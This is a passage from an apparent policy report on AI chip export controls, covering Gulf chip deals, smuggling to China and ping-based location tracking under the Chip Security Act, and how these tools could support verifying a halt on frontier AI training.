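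The argument about replacements is stronger, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used it against the GAIN AI Act. He wanted Chinese companies to stay dependent on American chips. The H200 decision tested that idea, and the results have been poor. The Chinese government reportedly made some companies buy Chinese and American chips in a ratio of 70 to 30 as a condition of importing the American ones, and told others to buy foreign chips only if strictly necessary. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales help China's AI companies in the short term without slowing its move to domestic chips. Earlier controls probably sped up that move, but selling more chips now does not seem to reverse it.

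Brookings made a different case for looser controls in February 2026. It argued that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is close, because a short lead would then be decisive, and that progress had stalled. The claim that progress had stalled now looks weak, because METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is speeding up AI research. By Brookings' own reasoning, that strengthens the case for strict controls.

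The controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by months rather than years, and have limited how widely China can use it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Tang and Tran add that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap China's capability or slow its growth, which makes it hard to judge whether the controls have succeeded.

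### What a halt could reuse

Export controls try to preserve the American lead in AI by slowing Chinese developers while American ones continue, and the GAIN AI Act would have sent more chips to American companies. A halt would have to restrict developers in both countries. BIS could not impose one on its own, because its powers concern exports, and training a model inside the United States is not an export. Congress would have to pass a new law to stop domestic training.

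The two policies can also work against each other. China has less reason to sign an agreement that freezes an American lead, and as it builds up its own chip industry, it weakens the bottleneck a halt would depend on. Supporters of a pause still see some value in the controls, because without them China might already have caught up, and the United States would have less room to follow Lifland's proposal to slow down first while it negotiates.

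Governments could adapt several of these tools to enforce a halt. They could use total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips an agreement covers, but would need to add a measure of memory, which TPP does not include. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States legal authority over TSMC's chips before they leave Taiwan. Inspectors could start their inventory of chips from licence applications and the monthly reports on sales in Southeast Asia and Brazil. The Diffusion Rule's national limits, which officials drafted in detail but never used, are the nearest existing model for a cap on each country's computing power.

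The November rule may be the most useful precedent because it regulates how people use chips after buying them. Its limit of 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) already works like a rough ceiling on training. Officials would have to make two changes to turn it into a limit on FLOP, the total number of computing operations. They would have to count how long each customer uses the chips, and apply the limit to customers instead of data centres. Cloud companies already have the usage data because they record it for billing.

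China's consent would be harder to get. Tang and Tran point out that American officials have little power to check what happens to a chip once it is in China. These controls all rely on American law and inspectors, and Beijing would hardly accept either as the way to enforce an agreement between equals. A halt would need joint rules and some way for each side to inspect the other.

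## Chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have capital, cheap energy and plenty of land, and both governments want to become major suppliers of AI computing power. In 2023 the US government restricted chip sales to them because it feared China would get the chips. Since May 2025 it has promoted the sales. The UAE's government and ten approved companies can now buy AI chips without a licence, while buyers in Saudi Arabia still need one.

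### From restriction to promotion

In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell its best chips to some customers in the Middle East. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this a general rule by extending the licence requirement from arms-embargoed states to country groups D:1 and D:4, where it saw a higher risk of diversion to China. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* uses the UAE, then in D:4, as its example. D:4 lists states that raise concerns over missile technology, so the new rule covered most of the Gulf regardless of each country's dealings with Chinese AI companies.

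The main Emirati buyer was G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. G42 had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42. G42 denied any improper ties, sold its Chinese holdings and agreed to remove the Huawei equipment.

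Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after both governments helped shape the terms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security, customer screening and the responsible use of AI, and Microsoft could seek penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke it. The deal moved G42 away from China, but it left much of the enforcement to Microsoft, which also profits from the business. By November 2025 Microsoft had, under its own licences, brought chips equivalent to about 7,000 H100s into the UAE and had permission for about 19,000 more.

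The larger agreements came in May 2025, when President Trump toured the Gulf. The UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. Its first big project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with American partners, using Nvidia's GB300 chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). In return, the UAE promised to tighten its protections against chip diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

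Neither government published a number of chips. Press reports at the time described a draft that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so G42's share over five years would be about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, the middle of the reported range of 1 to 1.5 million.

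In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, an AI company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had just founded with backing from the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain hopes to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which would put Saudi Arabia third behind the United States and China, according to Fortune (2025).

The chips took longer to arrive than the announcements suggested. The Commerce Department reportedly did not approve the first large Nvidia exports under the UAE agreement until October 2025, and those were for American companies rather than G42. On 19 November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, it authorised both G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements. That many GB300s are equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, more than the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have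 let most countries buy over three years without special approval.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which contains the full rule, BIS removed the country from groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, a group of close partners. That change alone would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS does not enforce it for countries in A:5. BIS therefore wrote a special clause that keeps the requirement for the UAE and exempts only approved buyers:

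- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Anthropic is not on the American list, so it would need a licence or a separate approval to install its own chips in the UAE. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

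National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that BIS widened the UAE's access to licence exceptions, which carry their own conditions. It corrects some newspaper reports that the UAE could now buy AI chips and military goods freely. For chips, both the recipient and every end user must be on an approved list. Companies apply to BIS to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which BIS consults on ordinary licences, have no stated role in that decision.

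G42's approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. BIS writes that G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. The rule doesn't define a US company. Moving a headquarters to the United States might satisfy the wording, but it would change little if the same people in Abu Dhabi still made the decisions.

BIS gives several reasons for the rule. The UAE became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2024, is the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, and has its own export controls. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. It says the UAE "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign against Iran in 2026. BIS also cites Emirati investment in the United States of over $1 trillion. That figure probably includes money promised but not yet invested, since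 in March 2025 the UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years.

Most of these reasons show that the UAE is a useful ally. Only the export controls and the resident officer are relevant to whether chips will be diverted, and the text contains no figures on inspections or past diversion. BIS notes that illicit procurement networks could try to exploit the UAE's favourable status and its busy ports.

### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

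No similar rule covers Saudi Arabia, which has long been in group D:4. The July rule changed only the UAE's group, and Morrison Foerster's list of the November 2026 changes does not include a new group for Saudi Arabia. The November rule restores the licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 to the written regulations. Humain therefore still needs a licence for advanced AI chips.

American companies also appear to need a licence to install chips in Saudi Arabia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's exemption for companies headquartered in the United States covers only the five countries it added in November, not the older country groups. As a result, Microsoft needs no licence to put GB300s in Abu Dhabi and could put them in Malaysia if someone files monthly reports, but it would have to apply for a licence to put them in Riyadh. This affects the 500-megawatt data centre that Elon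 Musk announced with Humain in November 2025.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Country group | A:5 since July 2026 | D:4 |
| Government and armed forces | No licence | Licence |
| Main national AI company | No licence for G42 until 6 April 2027 | Licence for Humain |
| American companies | No licence for the eight on the list | Licence |
| Authorisation of November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
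| Largest announced plan | Five-gigawatt campus | 600,000 Nvidia chips |

Much less is public about the chips that have reached Saudi Arabia than about those Humain plans to buy. Humain's chief executive announced the first shipment of Nvidia chips at the end of December 2025 (Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*, 2025). The company planned to open 100-megawatt sites in Riyadh and Dammam in early 2026, with the 18,000 chips from the May agreement as the first batch (RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*). There is no public total of the chips that have arrived since the first shipment.

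In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans to deploy another 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity, starting in the last quarter of the year. Larger deployments would follow from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. The plan is small compared with the 600,000 chips Humain said a year earlier it would buy.

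Money may limit Humain as much as licences do. The state oil company Aramco paid $2.6 billion for 49% of it (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, 2026), which implies that the whole company is worth about $5.3 billion. Even at $25,000 each, the price of an H100, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion. To buy them, Humain would have to borrow heavily, find customers who pay in advance or get much more money from the state.

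Washington has given no public reason for treating the two countries differently. The UAE had a head start with the Microsoft agreement and could point to its part in the war. The Saudi licence requirement is not a ban, as the November 2025 licences show, but it lets Washington refuse or delay each Saudi order. Washington has given up that power for the UAE's approved buyers.

### How much five gigawatts could train

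Three comparisons give the approximate number of chips that the Abu Dhabi campus could power:

- Humain's October plan allows 3.1 kilowatts for each chip. At that rate, five gigawatts would run 1.6 million chips, or about 4 million H100-equivalents if they are GB300s.
- Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, which scales up to 3.2 million.
- A million actual H100s need about 1.4 gigawatts with their cooling, so the campus could run 3.6 million of them.

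A reasonable middle estimate is 3.5 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly a tenth of the world's current AI computing power, and close to the roughly 4 million that have gone to China. The next table assumes that all the chips work on one training run at 40% of peak speed.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authorisation of 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 | 8 hours | 5 months |
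| Stargate UAE, one gigawatt | 700,000 | 1 hour | 3 weeks |
| Reported allocation for G42 | 1.25 million | 33 minutes | 12 days |
| Full campus, five gigawatts | 3.5 million | 12 minutes | 4 days |

In 100 days the full campus could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, about 24 times as many as Grok 4's training took. But its owners would probably use most of the chips for inference, and several companies would share the site. The campus will take years to finish. By then newer chips will do more work per watt, so its final capacity could be much higher, although computing capacity elsewhere will have grown too.

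The quantities are small so far. If G42 and Humain each received all 35,000 chips, together they would hold about 175,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of the world's stock. Either company could still train a model as large as Grok 4 in about five months if it had the skills and the data.

### Huawei, revenue and the alliance

Supporters of the sales, including David Sacks when he was the White House's AI adviser, argue that Gulf states will build AI whether or not the United States sells them chips. They say that if it refuses, Gulf states will turn to Huawei, and Chinese companies will set the region's technical standards. Huawei won much of the Gulf's mobile network business, and replacing a supplier is expensive once engineers have built systems around its equipment.

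For AI chips, this argument looks weak at the moment because Huawei has so few to sell. Its output is about 4% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's shipments have kept doubling every nine months, Huawei will make somewhat under 900,000 H100-equivalents this year. At that rate, supplying the Abu Dhabi campus would take Huawei's entire output for four years, and Chinese companies want the same chips. Huawei could still supply a few showcase projects, and its position may be stronger in the 2030s, so the argument supports keeping good relations with Gulf customers more than selling them as many chips as they want. Selling them Nvidia chips also does not guarantee that the Gulf will use American AI, because those chips can run Chinese models too.

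Revenue gives Nvidia a better reason to support the sales than it gives the US government. While chips are scarce, the sales bring in extra money only if Gulf buyers pay more than other buyers, or if the chips would otherwise have gone unused for lack of electricity. The second is a real possibility because American developers are short of power and the Gulf can build power stations quickly. Most of the planned UAE capacity would serve American companies anyway. Emirati investment in US data centres would also add American capacity, if it arrives.

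The United States has reasons besides AI to keep good relations with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both influence oil markets and help to contain Iran, and the UAE hosts American forces. Refusing to sell them the technology they most want would damage those relationships. But Washington was already approving sales under licence before July 2026, and the UAE helped in the war while it was still in D:4. The rule that rewarded the UAE with easier access to chips also eases its access to military goods, satellites and parts for nuclear power stations. Washington could have eased access to those and still required licences for AI chips.

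Critics also point to the Trump family's financial ties to the UAE. In May 2025, two weeks before Trump announced the UAE deal, World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family part-owns, said that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42. The White House denies any connection with the chip agreement, and the official reasons for the sales can be judged on their merits. But the overlap makes it harder for outsiders to trust that security reviews of G42 will be strict.

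### Diversion, surveillance and missiles

The oldest objection to the sales is that China will benefit. Secretly moving chips out of a large campus would be difficult because a rack of GB300s weighs well over a tonne and uses liquid cooling, and an inspector could count the racks. Small shipments that never reach their declared site are a greater danger, especially in a trading hub such as Dubai.

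Chinese companies could also use the chips in the Gulf, by buying them for a site there or renting computing power. G42's earlier business with Chinese companies makes this plausible. According to Mondaq, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance in May that the licence requirement for Chinese buyers applies even if the chips would stay in the UAE.

The November rule on remote computing closes much of the remaining gap, including for G42. BIS placed the rule among its restrictions on end uses and end users, which still apply to companies approved under the July rule. An approved company therefore needs a licence to serve Chinese customers above the rule's threshold, equivalent to about 300 GB300s, or less than 1% of G42's November 2025 allocation. BIS also threatens to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, which matters particularly for the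 UAE because it has a favourable status to lose. The rule's weakness is that it relies on operators to find out who really controls each customer, and they have a financial incentive not to check carefully.

Another objection is that Gulf governments could use the chips to monitor their own people. Both countries are monarchies that imprison critics. Researchers have traced spyware on the phones of dissidents and journalists to government customers in both countries, and in 2019 American officials concluded that ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a spying tool. More computing power would let security services transcribe and search far more calls and video. The July rule lets every Emirati government agency buy chips without a licence, and its conditions cover who receives the chips but not how officials use them on the population.

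Supporters of the sales point out that surveillance of this kind needs far fewer chips than frontier training, so blocking the large campuses would not prevent it. But this does not justify the exemption for the armed forces and security services. Washington could withdraw that exemption without affecting Microsoft's or OpenAI's plans.

Physical security has become a much more concrete worry since the war. Abu Dhabi is within range of Iranian missiles, and in March 2026 drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. An attack could destroy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Theft is a separate problem, because a company that runs its best model in the Gulf must protect the weights from local insiders, foreign intelligence services and the host government. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping their most capable models at home, but the Gulf sites would then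 be less valuable to them.

The objection about leverage depends on how fast the campuses grow. Under the licence system, Washington could slow the next shipment whenever a buyer broke its promises, but chips that had already arrived would keep running for years after a cut-off. Supporters reply that G42 and Humain will keep needing new chips, software and American customers, so each sale makes them more dependent on the United States. Their argument holds as long as Nvidia stays well ahead of its competitors. The United States could also become dependent on the UAE. If OpenAI served a large share of its users from Abu Dhabi, the UAE could threaten to interrupt the service.

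These objections are stronger against some sales than others. The risk is modest when an American company owns and operates the chips under a licence that limits its customers. An unlicensed sale to G42 or an Emirati ministry is riskier and has little added benefit, since the licence system had already allowed G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

Jensen Huang's departure as head of Nvidia in November 2026 may slow new deals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts, probably with more attention to end-use checks. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks the direction will stay the same because the deals are based on agreements between governments.

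### What a halt would ask of the Gulf

No published halt agreement has terms specific to the Gulf states. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would face the same limits as everyone else. The limits would immediately affect the UAE, because Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trains its own models. Its Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold above which the draft would ban training. The institute could keep using Falcon but could not train another model with that much compute.

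A halt would first require the United States to freeze or cap deliveries, which it could do quickly. BIS can change export rules without the usual notice and public comment, and it put the July rule into effect four days before publishing it. It could restore the licence requirement for the UAE in the same way and refuse new licences for Saudi Arabia. Acting early would make a large difference, since most of the five gigawatts is still only planned and data centres can't train models without chips. But if American companies went on buying chips at home, Gulf governments would see the freeze as an attempt to keep them behind and would have little reason to cooperate on anything else.

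Chips already in the Gulf could stay in place under monitoring. The region suits this fairly well because a few large, known sites hold most of its chips, and American companies will operate many of them. Inspectors would also need to cover the armed forces' chips, which the July rule made easier to buy. The Emirati government might object to foreigners in military buildings, and American cloud companies would certainly object to Chinese inspectors near their servers. Moving military AI chips to a separate monitored site would partly address the Emirati objection.

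The UAE has already accepted a bargain of this kind for nuclear power. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that can also produce material for a bomb, in return for American cooperation on civilian reactors. It has since built four reactors under international inspection. For AI, the equivalent would be to give up frontier training in exchange for a secure supply of permitted AI. But AI inspectors would have to watch much more closely, because reactor fuel is useless for a bomb without further processing, whereas the same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model.

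Saudi Arabia refused for years to renounce uranium enrichment, and the UAE's nuclear agreement with the United States lets the UAE ask for new terms if another country in the region gets a better deal. Negotiators of an AI agreement should expect the same rivalry. Offering both countries identical terms from the start would avoid rewarding whichever held out longer.

Guaranteed access to chips and models would probably matter more to both states than cash. They could reasonably ask for enough replacement chips to keep permitted services running, access to the best existing models on the same terms as American customers, and a promise that the United States would not cut them off over an unrelated dispute. They might also want a share in any international project that resumed development after the halt. Humain could still rent out computing power, since the draft leaves inference legal. Its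 aim of supplying 6% of the world's computing power would depend on how many new chips the agreement allowed.

Some compensation would still be due for half-built sites and broken contracts. At New Carlisle's cost of about $32 billion per gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $160 billion. Paying for the unbuilt part would make no sense, and completed sites would keep much of their value if they could keep running permitted models. The difficult claims would come from owners of power plants and of data halls that don't yet have chips, and from customers such as the American company that has reserved 50 megawatts from Humain for work that a halt might forbid.

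The United States could test some of these terms before any halt. When G42's approval lapses in April 2027, BIS could make renewal conditional on a register of G42's chips, regular inspections and records of large training runs. These conditions would also help keep the chips out of Chinese hands, so the United States would have a reason to impose them even if it never agreed to a halt.

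## Smuggled chips and ways of tracking them

An export licence specifies a buyer and a destination, but BIS can rarely confirm afterwards that the chips are still there. Export controls and any future recall both depend on knowing where the chips are. Smugglers have taken enough chips to China to matter for frontier training, and Congress is close to requiring American companies to check the location of chips they have exported.

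### How many chips have reached China

The most widely quoted estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory tracking, uses the figure in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who made the estimate for a Washington think tank in 2025, gave 140,000 as the middle of their range and thought the true number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. Researchers have to infer the number from court papers, resellers' advertisements and press investigations.

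If all 140,000 chips were H100s and worked together at 40% of peak speed, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about three and a half months. By Epoch AI's best guess, they would also have more computing power than Huawei's whole campus at Horinger. But many buyers probably hold them.

The same campaign group cites more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips smuggled in three months of 2025. At the 2024 estimate's prices of $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, that would be 20,000 to 28,000 chips. The figure is a minimum because it covers only sales that someone traced. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has called smuggling to China "just a fact" and fears that the cases his officers catch are "just the tip of the iceberg". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say there was no evidence of diversion.

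### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with secretly diverting servers worth billions of dollars to China (US Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). If the charges are true, a single network handled a trade of the same order as the estimate for all of 2024, which makes the lowest figures in the range hard to believe. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a much smaller case, in which the defendants allegedly meant to send chips worth millions of dollars to China through Thailand.

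The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, has taken much longer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over. House Democrats have asked whether anyone halted the Commerce inquiry and whether Nvidia contacted the investigators. In its statement, the Justice Department alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

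On 8 December 2026 prosecutors linked Megaspeed to smuggling in court papers, apparently for the first time. They added a Chinese businessman to the March server case and accused him of paying for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging for the servers to be shipped to China. They say some of those customers have ties to the Chinese military. The charges don't accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part, as Oreskovic (2026) notes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has tested the allegations.

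Diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happens several sales after the chips leave the company. A seller can screen the company that places an order but has much less power over whoever owns the chips two sales later, which is an argument for checking the chips themselves.

### Nvidia stops shipments to South-East Asia

A week after the November rule on remote access took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), it was unclear whether the halt would last only while the companies worked out how to comply. The reported halt did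 not include Brazil, the fifth country that BIS added to the licence requirement.

The halt affects honest buyers as well as smugglers. When neither the seller nor the government can tell which chips have been smuggled, they can restrict a whole region or accept some smuggling. President Trump seemed to favour restriction on 20 November. EconoTimes reports that he said his administration was keeping data centres out of other countries because China would end up with all of them. He threatened companies with "tremendous penalties" but gave no details, and his statement is hard to reconcile with his administration's sales to the Gulf.

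### What BIS can check

BIS is small for this task. In 2025 it had 500 to 600 staff, who also handle machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and every other product with both civilian and military uses. Congress raised its budget from $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year to about $235 million in 2026, an amount Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in about every five hours.

BIS relies on about a dozen export control officers abroad, each of whom may cover several countries. In 2025 one officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia. With help from other American officials, BIS made about 1,500 overseas inspections in the 2023 fiscal year, covering all controlled goods. An inspecting officer needs the cooperation of the host government and the chips' owner, and learns only where the chips were on that day.

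For each export violation, BIS can impose a civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison. In 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to China's largest chipmaker. Fines of this size probably deter large American companies, which have assets and reputations to lose, but do little to deter a foreign trading company that can close before investigators arrive.

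More money for enforcement would help, and it would probably be best spent on officers in South-East Asia. But the Megaspeed inquiry took about two years to produce charges, and a chip can do a lot of training in that time. The few inspectors could use automatic checks to decide where to go.

### How a location check works

The most discussed method is ping-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It has five steps:

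1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key of its own and keeps a matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that the right chip signed the right number. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
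5. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have travelled in that time.

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The true distance is normally much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

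Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia:

| Round trip | Greatest distance by fibre | What the server's owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 milliseconds | 80 km | The chip is in or very near Singapore |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | It is in the region, and not in China |
| 26 milliseconds | 2,600 km | It could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a slow network |

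Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is close, but a slow one proves very little. The server's location also matters, because a 1,000-kilometre circle around Singapore contains no part of China, while one around Hanoi includes Guangzhou. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

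*The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the same campaign group, gives the accuracy as about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Achieving that accuracy with one server would require a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so a worldwide system would need many servers close to the data centres. Strictly speaking, the check locates the secret key, so its reliability depends on how well the chip protects that key and how secure the servers are.

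### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who had proposed that unlicensed chips should stop working. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsors the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill history on wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*.

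Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips exported or transferred abroad. It would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be ping-based, but the department could also accept regular audits at the buyer's site or certificates from American companies that keep secure control of the chips. Companies would hold the location data and would have to notify the government if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

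Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that one of these options is enough and that the department chooses which. The law could therefore take effect without any chip ever responding to a ping. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones. An owner who knows the audit date can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice. The department could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

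Rehman's complaint about the deadline is harder to address. The original bill would have moved faster, and chip sales are growing quickly. Companies now sell about 9 million H100-equivalents a quarter, with around a fifth going outside the United States. At that rate, they would export some 7 million in a year before any requirement applied. A later software update could reach those chips, but only if their owners installed it.

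The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for companies to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the sudden progress to anger in both parties over Huang's testimony. The Senate must also pass the bill and the president must sign it.

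### What the industry objects to

Nvidia sums up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters answer that a location check needs none of these. The check sends back a signed number and no information about what the chip is computing, and a chip in the wrong country would keep running normally. The fact sheet overstates the Act by claiming that it forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, so companies could still add one.

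A location check does not give officials access to the content of messages, so some critics' comparison of the plan to the Clipper Chip is weak. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s, and it let police read users' messages. Privacy is a stronger argument against letting a government hold the location data, since a live map of every data centre would be valuable to a spy or an attacker. The bill would leave that data with the companies, which already collect each chip's temperature and power use.

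The dispute about feasibility has moved in the supporters' favour. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But the fact sheet reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and quotes Nvidia as calling software checks "technically feasible to develop". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. The tool lets customers follow their chips across data centres and could show which country they are in. Nvidia would not discuss whether it could prevent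 smuggling.

Trade associations also want proof that the method works at global scale before the law requires it. Supporters reply that nobody can get such proof without deploying the system. Both sides have a point. A prototype shows that the timing works, but not that millions of chips would respond reliably or that the keys would withstand an attack by a state. BIS could start with new chips for the five countries it added in November, where it can already set conditions because a licence is required.

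Industry groups also fear losing customers to foreign competitors. Supporters of tracking expect the opposite, because Washington could allow more exports if it knew where the chips went. The original text of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists larger and faster shipments to partner countries among the likely benefits, though that passage would not require BIS to approve any. Some buyers will dislike an American check on their equipment, but Huawei has far too few chips to supply many of them in the next few years.

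### Chips that pass the check, and chips that don't answer

A location check does not show what a chip is being used for. If a company in Johor rents its chips to a Chinese developer, the chips will pass every location check while training the developer's model. Under a halt, a chip in a declared data centre could be used in a forbidden training run and still pass its location check. Inspectors would need separate checks on how people use the chips.

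The method also does not work for a chip without a network connection. Some legitimate data centres, especially those used for secret work, have no link to the internet. The bill lets them use audits or certificates, so they would still depend on human inspectors.

When a chip stops responding, it is hard to tell whether it is broken, in storage, offline for security reasons or in another country. Roughly 11 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States. If 1% of them stopped responding each year for innocent reasons, there would be 110,000 false alarms a year, nearly as many as the chips that smugglers are thought to have taken to China in 2024. Investigators could look for sites where many chips stop responding together, and officials could require owners to return failed chips.

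## How the United States and China could verify a halt

Besides knowing where the chips are, the United States and China would each want evidence that the other had really stopped. Inspectors would have to answer three separate questions:

- Do the declared data centres keep to the limits?
- Are there data centres that nobody has declared?
- Does banned research go on?

With enough access, inspectors can already learn a lot about declared sites. Hidden sites and secret research are harder to find, and will become harder still if dangerous training needs fewer chips.

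### Counting chips and chip-hours

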